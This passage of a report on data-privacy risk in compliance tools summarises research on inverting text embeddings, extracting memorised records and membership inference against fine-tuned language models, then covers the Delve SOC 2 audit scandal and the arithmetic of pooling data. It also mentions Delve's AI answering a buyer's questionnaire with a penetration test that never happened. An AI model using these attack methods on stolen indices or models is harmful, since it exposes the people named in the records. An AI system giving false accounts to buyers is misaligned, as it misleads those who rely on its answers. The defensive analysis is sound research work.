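The clinical notes are the closest of these to regulated data. They came from a hospital dataset in which researchers had replaced the removed names with invented ones. The attack recovered only about a quarter of the notes word for word but 89% of the full names, so the rate of exact recovery understates the loss of privacy. Some errors were small, such as "Arpson" for the surname Arntson, and a thief who wanted to know whom a bank suspected could probably use such a near match.

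Length gives much better protection. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiments and reported 94% in the setting where Morris and colleagues had reported 92%. But on four collections of unfamiliar texts, each averaging about 127 tokens, its word-match scores were only 36% to 44%, against 52% to 60% in the original, and common words account for part of any such score. Search tools often split documents into passages of a few hundred tokens, longer than anything in these tests. A thief could probably recover little verbatim text from a long report, but analysts' notes, chat messages and payment descriptions are short, so they have less of this protection.

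Seputis and colleagues also embedded passwords from a real leak. One attack model recovered 36% of the easy passwords and 4% of the hard ones, while another recovered none. They embedded each password by itself, so a password in the middle of a long transcript should be harder to recover.

Elaasar and Lopes ran the same kind of attack in 2026 on newer embedding models, with 800 texts in each category. The 68-character note about the barn conversion is within the range of lengths they tested. They allowed only five rounds of correction and kept a single candidate, so a patient attacker might do better. But their health-related texts were general prompts, often with stock openings that are easy to guess, and they didn't measure how many names or numbers the attack recovered. Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about 62 hours on five graphics processors. After training it once, an attacker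 could use it on any index built with that model.

### When the embedding model is unknown

All the text-reconstruction attacks compared in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) need either access to the embedding model or some leaked texts with their embeddings. The method in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) does not require training a new attack for each embedding model, but it still has to query the model and recovers the main meaning more than the exact words.

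*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a partial way around this requirement. The method assumes that separately trained models arrange texts in much the same pattern, even though the numbers differ. The thief embeds a large set of unrelated texts with a model they have, then trains a translator between those embeddings and the stolen ones. The two sets need not share any texts. Training rewards translations that look like genuine embeddings, return to their starting point when translated back, and preserve the distances between texts. The thief can then apply inversion to the translated embeddings.

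A test of this used 50 e-mails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. For the best pair of embedding models, according to an AI judge, the reconstructed texts revealed something about 80% of the e-mails, though this could be as little as the fact that an e-mail concerned an expense report.

The method worked less well on medical records. When the researchers translated embeddings between models from different families, the correct match ranked first among 8,192 records in 1% to 60% of cases. When they guessed ten diseases for each record, at least one was right for 9% to 36% of records, but untranslated embeddings scored 3% to 20%. The attack also needs many stolen embeddings. In one test, 50,000 worked nearly as well as a million, while 10,000 were almost useless. A large bank's index would easily exceed 50,000. But the translator had trained on both models' embeddings of general encyclopaedia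 text, and a thief whose embeddings from one model covered only bank records might find the task harder.

### Redrawing scanned pages

Some newer search systems embed a picture of each page instead of its text, which suits invoices and other scans. They store about a thousand embeddings per page, one for each small square of the image. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, trained an image generator on about 683,000 public pages to redraw a page from these embeddings alone.

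On 2,000 test pages, the redrawn versions contained 47% of the words and 45% of the tokens the researchers classed as sensitive (numbers, capitalised words and acronyms). Picking the most similar page from the training collection would have given 23% and 15%. The attack also always identified which of 13 public models had produced the embeddings. But against a second search model, it recovered only 8% of the words, fewer than picking the most similar page did.

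In one section of a redrawn table, 59 of 60 numbers were right, though the researchers picked that page as an illustration, so it may not be typical. A thief would have no sure way of finding the wrong number, because the generator fills gaps with plausible digits. A redrawn invoice is therefore more useful for learning about a business relationship than for copying an account number.

Simple changes to an index can make inversion much harder. Seputis and colleagues rounded each number in an embedding to 8 bits, which on one dataset cut their reconstruction score from 59 to 19 out of 100 with no measurable loss in search quality. Adding a little random noise also worked, but too much harms the search. For page images, Liu, Zhang and Xiao merged embeddings in groups of three, which cut word recovery to about 8% with almost no loss in search quality. Shuffling the embeddings seemed just as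 effective until the researchers trained a model to restore the order. The other defences may also be weaker against an attacker who adapts to them. The rounding test, for example, used an attack model that had never trained on rounded embeddings, and an attacker could train one that had.

### Records inside a trained model

Vendors often adapt a general language model to compliance work by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as past alerts and reports. The model may memorise some passages from these examples and be able to reproduce them. Researchers use the term "extraction" for recovering these passages, usually by giving the model the start of a record and letting it continue.

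According to *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), extraction attacks on fine-tuned models often assume that the attacker has both the original model and the fine-tuned one. An ordinary user of a product would not realistically have both, but a thief could. The intruders at Fireworks reached clients' unfinished models, and anyone can download the open-weight models that such clients usually start from.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned a model on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System to suggest diagnoses. When they gave it the beginning of each record, its answers reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information, about one for every three records. Of these, 2,212 were dates or ages, which identify few people by themselves. The other items were 901 names, which can belong to doctors as well as patients,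 and 79 locations.

The researchers then read 200 answers that overlapped noticeably with the records. They found 30 identifying details that their detection software had missed and 98 other sensitive details, such as a history of alcohol abuse. They had deliberately left identifying details in the training data. A hospital would normally use software to remove them first, but the 30 missed details suggest that some would remain.

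Longer prompts led to more copying. When prompted with the first 50 tokens of a record, the model copied a run of at least 30 tokens in about 2% of its answers. With 500 tokens, the figure rose to 28%. The original model's rate with the longer prompt was 7%, presumably because hospital records contain many standard phrases. Someone who already has 500 tokens of a patient's record also has less left to learn from the model.

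Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, studied names that a model reads in training but never has to write. They fine-tuned a small model on 26,306 German discharge summaries to draft follow-up plans, then gave it the 50 tokens before each name. Over several training runs, it completed an average of about one name correctly per run. It also produced a name belonging to someone else in the dataset about 1,562 times per run. That total greatly exaggerates the leak, because the model produced 1,940 such matches before fine-tuning, since a common German surname is likely to match somebody. However, in one run, fine-tuning raised the number of different names from 719 to 1,334, so the model probably memorised some of them.

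The same correction applies to their test with about 30,000 synthetic financial texts. The fine-tuned model completed 3,601 names correctly and the original model completed 3,402, so most of the correct answers could apparently be guessed from the surrounding text.

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) reports a clearer effect in an experiment on Enron's e-mails, using a type of language model that fills gaps in a text. The attacks recovered almost nothing before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning with five passes through the e-mails, 18% to 35% of what the attacks produced was correct.

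### What makes leakage worse

More rounds of training increase memorisation, and a vendor can't prevent this just by stopping when the model performs best. In the Yale experiment, copying had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the records, but diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. Li and colleagues also found more memorisation in larger models.

Researchers disagree about how much repetition in the training data affects what can be extracted from a model. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) describes it as one of the strongest factors in earlier research. But Szep and colleagues found that the number of times a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they could extract it. The findings may differ because much of the earlier work counted repeats of whole passages, whereas a name can recur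 in many different contexts. Some of the most frequent names in the Munich data were in page headers, which were of little use to the model in training. A compliance tool that keeps every draft of a suspicious activity report would repeat whole passages about the carpenter, so the vendor should remove near-duplicates before training.

The evidence here doesn't support a simple rule linking dataset size to leakage. Each record has more influence on a model trained on a small dataset, which might increase leakage, but Szep and colleagues got far fewer names from a model trained on 2,553 pathology reports than from the one trained on discharge summaries. They attribute this partly to the smaller dataset and partly to the reports containing fewer names. The number of training passes and the density of personal details may matter more than the number of files.

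The training method can greatly affect how well these attacks work. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compares full fine-tuning, which adjusts every number in the model, with LoRA, which trains a small set of added numbers. When GPT-2 was trained on the same data both ways, an attack detected 82.6% of training texts after full fine-tuning but only 1.5% after LoRA. GPT-2 is old and small, so the gap may be different for current models. Szep and colleagues also used a form of LoRA, which might help explain why they recovered so few names exactly.

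### Was this record in the training data?

That last attack was membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Membership can be sensitive by itself. If a bank trained a model only on customers it had reported, anyone who showed that the carpenter's record was in the training data would know the bank had reported her.

These attacks work because a model usually assigns a higher probability to text it was trained on than to similar new text. An attacker can compare the fine-tuned model's predictions with the original model's. The method above needs only one run of each model per record.

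Large general models are harder to attack this way. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested models of up to a billion parameters that had not been fine-tuned. Given one random text from the training set and one from outside it, their attack would pick the training text less than 70% of the time in practical settings. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

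Membership inference is also less useful for searching a whole customer base, because most of its matches can be wrong even when its detection rate is high. Suppose a thief tests the records of 100,000 customers, of whom 500 were in the training set, using a test that detects 80% of training records and wrongly flags 1% of others. The test flags 400 customers who were in the training set and 995 who weren't, so about 71% of the flags are wrong. The thief also needs a copy of each record to test. The technique may be more useful to a client that suspects its vendor of training on its data, because the client already has the records, although it would also need sufficient access to the model.

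### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of a computation. In training, the usual method is to cap the influence of each record on each update to the model and add random noise. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

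Adding or removing the carpenter's record can raise the probability of any result to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance, δ, for rare failures. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. A procedure that published each record with probability δ could still meet the definition, so δ should be well below one divided by the number of records. With 26,306 records and δ = 0.00001, such a procedure would publish about 0.26 records on average.

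Suppose a test for whether the carpenter's record was in the training set has a 1% false positive rate. If ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the chance that the test detects her record when it is there is at most 2.718 × 0.01 + 0.00001, or about 2.7%, which makes the test nearly worthless. If ε = 6, e^ε is about 403, and the same formula gives more than 400%. The definition would then allow the test to detect her record almost every time, though real attacks may detect it much less often. A vendor's claim of differential privacy therefore promises very little unless the vendor also gives its epsilon.

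The guarantee also normally covers one record rather than one person. If the carpenter has five records in the training set, an epsilon of 1 per record becomes 5 for her. Since e^5 is about 148, that would again allow almost certain detection in the same example.

The accuracy lost to differential privacy varies widely. In the Munich experiments, it lowered the score for follow-up plans only from 0.719 to 0.701 on average. With epsilon at 6, accuracy in classifying financial texts fell from 87% to 75%, and the score for extracting information from the pathology reports fell from 0.86 to 0.55. The pathology set was by far the smallest, which may partly explain the larger drop, because noise that averages out over many records can hide the patterns in a few thousand. The difference in tasks may also have contributed.

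The benefits were also uneven. The number of names matching the discharge summaries fell from about 1,562 to 327, far below the original model's 1,940. Reduced memorisation can't bring the count below that of a model that never saw the summaries, so part of the drop must come from a change in how the private model writes. Szep and colleagues noticed that their private models sometimes repeated themselves. On the financial texts, the number of correctly completed names hardly changed, from 3,601 to 3,563.

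In another experiment, researchers trained a finished model to prefer text with the names masked. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this cut matching names from 5,469 to 18 and lowered the task score from 0.739 to 0.701. This method looks like a better trade-off for a product that outsiders can only query. But it offers no mathematical guarantee, and someone who stole the whole model could try to reverse the effect with further training.

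*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that Google trained with differential privacy from the beginning. The paper warns that fine-tuning with differential privacy protects the fine-tuning data but not the original training data. This is a smaller problem for a compliance vendor, because the regulated records are usually in the fine-tuning data.

### Stealing the files is usually easier

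None of the companies in the cases above has reported that anyone inverted an embedding or extracted records from a stolen model. The attackers had little reason to, since one set of credentials gave access to Uber's store of driving licences, and CodeWall says it reached readable passages in Lilli with $20 worth of AI processing.

Training a model to invert OpenAI's embeddings would cost about $300 if a suitable graphics processor rents for a dollar an hour. For most thieves, cost is a smaller problem than the quality of what they recover. A forger needs the licence itself and an identity thief needs the right number, so a plausible reconstruction with one wrong digit is of little use to either.

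A thief who wants to know whether a bank is investigating a particular company might not need to invert the embeddings, that is, reconstruct text from them. With access to the same embedding model, the thief could embed a phrase such as "suspected money laundering by" followed by the company's name, and look for close matches in the stolen index. A match wouldn't prove that a report exists, but the thief would know which embeddings to invert first.

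### When to treat the theft as a breach of the records

A company that loses an index should normally assume it has lost the text as well. An encrypted index is a reasonable exception if the key was stored elsewhere and is still safe. Morris and colleagues, Elaasar and Lopes, and Liu, Zhang and Xiao all recommend protecting embeddings like the documents they came from. Embedding long passages and rounding the numbers reduce what a thief can read today, but the thief keeps the copy and can try again with better methods. The company shouldn't count on the thief not knowing which embedding model it used, because the name may well be in the settings stolen with the index. Deleting a customer's file doesn't help if its embedding remains in the index or a backup.

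What can be recovered from a stolen model depends on its training data. If the vendor fine-tuned it only on invented records, the fine-tuning exposes no customer data. If the vendor used real records with the names masked, the risk comes mainly from details the masking missed and from descriptions that identify someone without a name. The theft of a language model fine-tuned on identifiable reports should count as a data breach unless the vendor can show strong protection, such as differential privacy with a small epsilon for each person.

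The company can also test the model. It has the training records, so it can prompt the model with the true beginning of each one, which few thieves could do. It should run the same prompts through the original model to rule out guesses, and warn the people whose details only the fine-tuned model can complete. Finding no such people wouldn't prove that the records are safe, because a better attack might still succeed. These experiments also have little bearing on models that return only a risk score. Such a model can't reproduce a report about the carpenter, but someone with her record might still be able to find out whether the bank had used it for training.

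## Delve: leaked audit reports and the worth of a certificate

Before a bank licenses an anti-money-laundering tool, its security team usually asks for a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor assesses the vendor's security controls. Many vendors prepare for that audit with software from another company, such as the American start-up Delve. In late 2025 Delve's clients learned that a spreadsheet linking to hundreds of their draft audit reports had been open to anyone. In March 2026 an anonymous former client used those drafts to argue that the audits were fake, which Delve denies.

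### What an audit tool collects

Audit preparation traditionally involves taking screenshots, updating spreadsheets and filling in documents, according to *Delve gets $32M to delve deeper into the world of agentic AI* (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Audit tools try to automate this work. *Delve Compliance Scandal Exposes AI Vendor Risk Gaps* (Curry, 2026) reports that Delve advertised AI agents that gather evidence by connecting to Amazon's cloud, the code-hosting site GitHub and the chat service Slack. An audit tool may end up with a client's network diagram, supplier list, security policies, risk assessment, vulnerability scans and the names of the people in charge. If the connections are live, it may also hold credentials.

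The audit file for the company that drafts reports about the carpenter could show which cloud provider stores her data, which inference provider receives it and who administers the system, though it wouldn't contain her name.

Suppose an attacker knows of a flaw in one hosting product and has stolen the audit files of 500 companies. Sixty of the companies use the product, eight of those handle health or bank records, and three of the eight have scan results listing a weakness they haven't fixed. The attacker can start with those three and send each one's head of engineering a convincing e-mail that mentions the real auditor and audit dates. Some of this information is already public, and the diagrams in the files go out of date, so the files mainly save the attacker the work of researching 500 companies one by one.

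### A spreadsheet open to anyone

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 after leaving MIT. In July 2025 it had more than 500 client companies and raised $32 million, according to *Delve Raises $32M Series A to Build AI Agents for Compliance* (2025), an announcement from its lead investor, Insight Partners. Security chiefs at Fortune 500 companies also invested. Their backing may have reassured buyers, but it was not an independent assessment because they stood to gain from Delve's sales.

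In late December 2025, an anonymous sender e-mailed several hundred of Delve's clients to say that the company had left a Google spreadsheet open to the public. The spreadsheet had a row for each audit report, with the client's name, cloud provider, audit dates and contact address, and a link to the draft report. The fullest account is *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), by a pseudonymous former client who investigated with people from other client companies.

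Kaushik wrote to clients a few days later. He blamed "human error", described the contents as "high level customer information and links to draft audit reports", and said that no outsider had got into Delve's platform, its connections to clients or any database of sensitive data. Delve had closed access to the document at once. He didn't say whether strangers could have opened the drafts through the links. DeepDelver said that they could, and that the drafts contained signatures, personal details and confidential network diagrams.

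Delve later gave a different account. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik wrote that an attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretences, copied internal data and used it for a smear campaign. Both accounts could be true, since a hostile customer could have copied a spreadsheet that Delve had left open by mistake. DeepDelver also describes probing the system by trying other addresses in Delve's API, and receiving details of an audit. Delve's account gives clients more reason to worry, because a thief who took other internal data may have more than the drafts.

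If the allegations about the audits are right, most of the drafts revealed little about clients' real defences, because they shared the same text. An attacker could still use the diagrams and contacts, and might guess that many of the defences described didn't exist. One client, a subsidiary of a listed company, had replaced the standard text with a detailed description of its own systems, so the leak probably exposed more about it than about clients that had put less effort into their reports.

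DeepDelver also claims that most of Delve's "integrations" were just forms for uploading screenshots. If so, Delve held fewer live credentials than its advertising implied. Kaushik disputes this and points to more than 600 automated tests.

### Who writes a SOC 2 report

Oliver explains in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards for SOC 2 and that only a licensed accounting firm may carry out the examination. The result is an auditor's opinion with supporting detail, not a certificate, although companies often display it as a badge and call themselves certified. Many companies also obtain a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard.

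The vendor writes much of a SOC 2 report itself. The table sets the normal division of work beside the allegations about Delve's drafts.

| Part of the report | Who should write it | What DeepDelver alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's opinion | The auditor | Delve wrote it in advance |
| Management's assertion that the report is accurate | The vendor | The client signed a prepared text |
| Description of the system | The vendor | Almost all of it came from a template, apart from a few paragraphs, a diagram and a staff chart |
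| Controls, tests and results | The vendor lists the controls, and the auditor designs the tests and records the results | Delve wrote the tests and results in advance |
| Other information, such as the vendor's reply to a failed test | The vendor, if it wishes | No specific allegation |

A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often between three months and a year. Suppose a vendor's rule is to close departing employees' accounts within a day. For Type I, the auditor checks that the vendor has a suitable procedure in place. For Type II, the auditor also picks a sample of people who left during the period and compares the dates they left with the dates their accounts were closed. A Type II report on three months therefore takes more than three months, so Delve's promise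 of compliance "in days" could at best have meant the preparation or a Type I report.

Each report covers only the system it names. A vendor might have its main platform audited and leave out an AI drafting tool it added later. The report must cover security, but the vendor chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A report on security alone need not test whether the vendor deletes customers' records when it promised to.

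When a control fails a test, the auditor records an exception. The overall opinion can still be favourable if the failures weren't serious enough, so a buyer who reads only the opinion may miss the exceptions. A few exceptions can be mildly reassuring, because they suggest that the auditor did test the controls.

A report also lists controls that the vendor leaves to its clients, such as requiring two-step login for their own staff. If a bank doesn't require it, the auditor's favourable opinion of the vendor doesn't cover that gap. The vendor may also leave its subprocessors' controls out of the audit, in which case the buyer has to ask for the cloud host's and inference provider's reports separately.

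### What DeepDelver counted

DeepDelver analysed 575 leaked files, of which 81 were ISO 27001 forms and 494 were SOC 2 reports, including 259 of Type II. A text search found the same sentence about scanning devices in 493 of the SOC 2 reports, and a sentence with the same grammatical mistake in 492.

These figures are the best known but the weakest evidence, because the shared sentences came from the system description, which a client may legitimately base on a template. Two reports that share a sentence can also differ everywhere else. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, nevertheless described the investigation as finding 493 "nearly identical" reports. In a lawsuit discussed below, the plaintiffs allege at least 494 fabricated reports, the number DeepDelver examined.

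The test results are harder to explain. In all 259 Type II reports, the auditor supposedly couldn't test the same four controls because nothing had happened to trigger them: no client had had a security incident, a cyber incident or a significant change in staff roles, and none had lost a customer. Even if each company had a 99% chance of keeping all its customers for three months, the chance that all 259 would do so is about 7% (0.99^259). At 90% each, it is less than one in a hundred billion. The statement about security incidents was also missing the same verb in every report.

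Some drafts already contained the auditor's conclusions while the parts for the client to fill in were still blank. Others contained random letters that somebody had typed into the spreadsheet, apparently to test a program that generated the reports. When DeepDelver compared drafts with final versions, the only difference was the auditor's signature, though the article shows just a few of these comparisons.

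Kaushik has confirmed that the spreadsheet was Delve's. If the drafts are also genuine, they are strong evidence that software filled in the auditors' conclusions before anyone had examined the client. They don't prove that the auditors did no testing, since an auditor could in principle check everything and then sign a standard text. But some of that text would almost certainly have been false for some clients.

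Other allegations rest more on the former clients' word. DeepDelver writes that Delve supplied minutes of board meetings that never took place and marked training as complete for employees who had done none. The writer admits that their own company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate and kept quiet about false answers it had given to buyers. People rarely invent such admissions, but the writer has a motive to blame Delve.

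### Delve's answer and what followed

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies that the company conducts audits or issues reports. Delve says it collects evidence and provides a draft for the client to edit, and that licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Delve attributes the similarities between reports to standard industry templates. Templates reasonably explain similar policies and descriptions, but they don't explain identical test results.

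The company also apologised for falling short of its own standards. It removed some audit firms from its network, offered clients free re-audits and penetration tests, and stopped all automation that interacted with audits, the kind DeepDelver had criticised. None of this amounts to an admission, and Delve may have done it to calm its clients.

Curry reported that Delve had halted product demonstrations and that Insight Partners had removed a public post about its investment. Garry Tan, chief executive of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, confirmed that it had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down (see Hills, *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims*). According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), Kocalar called the departure "parting ways", and the founders repeated their denial in a video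 on 3 April. Several well-known clients announced that they were moving to rivals.

A proposed class action in Texas names Delve and two companies involved in a later breach as defendants, according to the compliance news site ComplianceHub. The lawsuit's claims are unproven. No regulator is publicly known to have acted against Delve, although some of its clients handle American health records.

The accounting profession has responded more broadly through peer review, in which other accountants periodically inspect an audit firm's work. AICPA rules require these reviews to include SOC 2 work if the firm does any. AICPA vice-president Carl Mayes said that some firms were "leaning too heavily" on outside SOC platforms, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Reviewers should now treat audits with identical reports, risk assessments, sample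 sizes and tests as failing professional standards. Reviewers who suspect this will often compare about five audits.

A copied audit report can look good by itself, so detecting the copying requires comparing several reports. A bank that receives only one vendor's report can't do this, but it could compare reports from two vendors that used the same auditor. Peer review can also come late. Lema AI's *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* points out that a new firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols. A firm signing 20 reports a month could therefore issue 360 before anyone inspected its work.

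### What a sound report leaves out

An honest auditor checks whether the vendor's controls match its description and meet the SOC 2 criteria. The auditor doesn't normally count the people whose records the vendor holds or ask whether it needs those records. If a product keeps every identity scan until a client changes the setting, as IDScan.net's did, an auditor could correctly conclude that retention works as documented.

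A buyer also can't usually learn from the report which data a valid credential gives access to. Suppose a vendor reviews its access keys every quarter, and the auditor confirms that all the reviews took place. The auditor would record "no exceptions" whether each key opened only one tenant's index or a single key opened them all. Similarly, an auditor might have found Uber's alerts in working order, even though they didn't go off during the theft.

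Auditors usually check only a sample, even for the controls they test. Suppose 500 people left a vendor during the year and the vendor failed to close ten of their accounts. An auditor who checks 25 leavers at random has about a 60% chance of finding none of the ten. That risk may be acceptable if the audit is meant to judge whether the procedure generally works, but an intruder needs only one open account.

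Buyers often send a questionnaire to fill such gaps, and vendors increasingly use AI to answer it. DeepDelver writes that Delve's AI answered about 70% of one questionnaire using the company's policies. Because the policies were inaccurate, its answers to a prospective client included a 200-hour penetration test that had never taken place. The buyer might have taken the match between the answers and the policies as confirmation, although the answers were drawn from those policies.

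Some buyers asked for the penetration test report itself, and DeepDelver's company lost deals as a result. Others never opened its SOC 2 report. Jackson Lewis' *The Delve Scandal* (2026) argues that such a report can't be a box-ticking exercise, and these buyers show that asking for the underlying document can make a difference. The price was another warning sign, because DeepDelver's company paid $6,000 for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and the 200-hour test together. Even if the whole fee had gone to the test, that would have been $30 an hour for specialist work.

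### Are certified companies breached less often?

Defenders of certificates can fairly argue that certificates enforce a minimum standard. To get a genuine Type II report, a small vendor has to decide who may access what, remove leavers' access and keep records that an outsider can check. It might do none of this if no client demanded the report. Several of the failures described earlier were basic, such as databases without passwords, and a competent audit might have caught them, though it would have been less likely to catch an intruder using a valid key.

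The allegations concern one vendor and the audit firms it worked with. Delve was a small part of the market. Its rival Vanta had annual recurring revenue of about $220 million, and another, Drata, had $98 million in January 2025, according to Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI*. DeepDelver's figures don't show that either company's clients received bad audits. RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) extends the charge to the whole market, comparing it to the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal, but RISCPoint has a commercial interest in the subject. The AICPA's concern is better evidence of a wider problem. Its Journal of Accountancy warned about "fast and easy" SOC work on 1 February, more than six weeks before DeepDelver published, but gave no estimate of how many firms are at fault.

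There seems to be no good published study of whether certified companies suffer fewer breaches, and the case most often connected with Delve doesn't settle the question. LiteLLM, a widely used piece of open-source software for connecting programs to language models, had obtained its SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certificate through Delve. In March 2026 attackers stole the credentials for publishing LiteLLM and released two malicious versions, which were available for about 40 minutes (ComplianceHub). Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies, was among the victims and confirmed the breach (Nolan, 2026). Criminals claimed to have taken four terabytes of its data, including passports and video interviews.

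The plaintiffs in the Texas lawsuit argue that Mercor relied on LiteLLM's certificates, and treat LiteLLM's later move to Vanta as an implicit admission that those certificates were inadequate. But any company would want to leave a discredited supplier. It is unclear whether a rigorous audit would have stopped the theft of a publishing credential. An auditor might have insisted on stronger protection for the publishing account, or might have sampled other controls and never looked at it.

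Comparing breach rates between companies with and without a SOC 2 report could mislead in either direction. Companies usually seek a report because they want to sell to large clients, so they may hold more valuable data and attract more attacks. They may also notice and report more of their breaches. But they probably have more money for security, with or without an audit. A better study would follow similar companies over several years and compare those that had just completed their first Type II audit with those still waiting for one. Cyber insurers may be best placed to do this, since they often ask about certificates and later see the claims.

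## Does pooling data with one vendor raise the expected loss?

A bank that has read a vendor's audit report closely may still not know how pooling its customers' records with those of the vendor's other clients changes its own risk. Simple arithmetic helps to estimate that change.

Suppose 100 firms each hold a million records, and each has a 2% chance per year of a breach that exposes all of them. If the firms keep their data apart, breaches expose an average of 100 × 0.02 × 1 million = 2 million records a year. If they all move their records to one vendor that also has a 2% chance per year of a breach that exposes everything, the average is still 0.02 × 100 million = 2 million.

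But pooling makes a very large loss much more likely. With separate storage, at least one firm has a breach in about 87% of years, but ten would need to have one in the same year for the total to reach 10 million records. The chance of that is about 3 in 100,000. With pooled storage, the chance of a breach in any year is 2 in 100, but a breach exposes all 100 million records. A loss of at least 10 million records is therefore nearly 600 times as likely as with separate storage.

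The carpenter, whose record is one of the 100 million, faces a 2% risk either way. Pooling raises the expected loss only if losing 100 million records at once does more than 100 times the harm of losing one million. It might do less, since a gang can take out only so many fraudulent loans. But it might do more, because if scans of most adults' licences were for sale, a scan would be weak proof of identity for everyone, including people whose licences hadn't been stolen.

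### The vendor's copy is usually an extra one

The example assumes that the firms delete their own records when they hire the vendor, but they seldom can. The bank needs the carpenter's details to run her account, so the vendor's copy is a second one. If each copy has an independent 2% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98², or 3.96%. Across all 100 firms, the average number of people whose data leaks rises from 2 million a year to almost 4 million. A third copy at an inference provider, with the same risk, would raise the carpenter's chance to 5.9%.

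A very secure vendor makes this increase smaller but can't lower her overall risk. Even one with a 0.2% chance of a breach would raise it from 2% to about 2.2%. Her risk can fall only if the arrangement removes data from somewhere else, as when a car rental firm sends licences to a specialist and keeps no scans itself.

The sum also overstates the added risk when a vendor holds only pseudonymous tables, and understates it when a vendor holds keys to its clients' own data stores, as Fireworks did for Uber.

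### Would a specialist defend the data better?

Where the vendor's copy replaces the clients' copies, pooling could reduce the average loss. A vendor can pay people to watch its systems at night, which a shop with one scanner can't do. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study of breaches around the world, reports that ransomware disproportionately affects small organisations and that they are often short of resources. Obscurity may not protect them much. A passage quoted in Cyber Readiness Institute's *2026 Verizon Cyber Report* (2026) calls many of the attacks opportunistic and says the victims' industry and revenue mattered less than their stolen credentials or unpatched devices.

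TechCentral.ie's *As data breaches grow costlier, ungoverned AI creates new risks* reports that in IBM's 2026 study of 602 breached organisations, systems on a company's own premises had more breaches than those in any kind of cloud. This also seems to favour vendors, but a count of breaches can't show which was safer without figures for how much data the companies kept in each place.

Many vendors also seem careless about security. Verizon found that only 23% of third-party organisations had fully fixed missing or badly configured multi-factor authentication (the extra login step) on their cloud accounts. Resolving half of the problems with weak passwords and wrongly set permissions took almost eight months. Verizon gives no comparable figures for the vendors' clients, who may be worse.

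A large store of data may also attract more attackers. Suppose a specialist would have a 1% chance of a breach if it faced the same attacks as an ordinary firm, but its size attracts three times as many serious attempts. Its chance of a breach is then about 3%, which is higher than the 2% each client would face on its own. It's hard to say how strong this effect is in practice, since some intruders, perhaps including those at Fireworks, aren't looking for personal data.

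Pooling also means that all the clients' losses happen together, but separate firms aren't fully independent either, because they often buy the same software. Suppose half of each firm's 2% risk comes from a flaw in a product that all 100 firms use, which attackers exploit everywhere before anyone can fix it. The chance of losing at least 10 million records in a year is then about 1%, instead of the 3 in 100,000 it would be if breaches were independent. The shared flaw removes most of the protection that separate storage seemed to offer against a very large loss.

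### What a vendor has reason to spend

How well a vendor defends its clients' data depends partly on what a breach would cost the vendor. The standard way to analyse this is a model that Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, published in 2002. A firm has a store of data with a probability v of a breach if it spends nothing more on security, and a breach would cost it L. Spending an amount z lowers the probability to S(z, v). The firm chooses z to maximise its net benefit:

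[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

It should therefore keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar.

The model assumes that no amount of money buys perfect security, as Gordon and Loeb's own school explains (Robert H. Smith School of Business (2024)), and that each extra dollar adds less security than the one before. It also assumes that the firm decides once, for a single period, and cares only about its average loss. For two broad families of S, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend is never more than vL/e, or about 37% of the expected loss. The best amount is often far lower. *Investing in Cybersecurity* notes that mathematicians have extended the result to many other functions, and that Willemson and Hausken found cases where it fails.

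To apply the model to pooling, suppose that each stolen record does $10 of harm and that any holder of data starts with a 10% yearly chance of a breach. Spending $4 million halves that chance, and spending $12 million cuts it to a quarter. These figures follow S = v / (1 + z/4), a function from one of the two families, with z in millions of dollars. The table shows how much each holder would choose to spend.

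| Who holds the data | Holder's own loss from a breach | Best spend per year | Chance of a breach | Average records lost per year, all 100 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm separately | $10 million | Nothing | 10% | 10 million |
| A vendor that bears all the harm | $1 billion | $16 million | 2% | 2 million |
| A vendor that bears a quarter of it | $250 million | $6 million | 4% | 4 million |
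| A vendor that bears 4% of it | $40 million | Nothing | 10% | 10 million |

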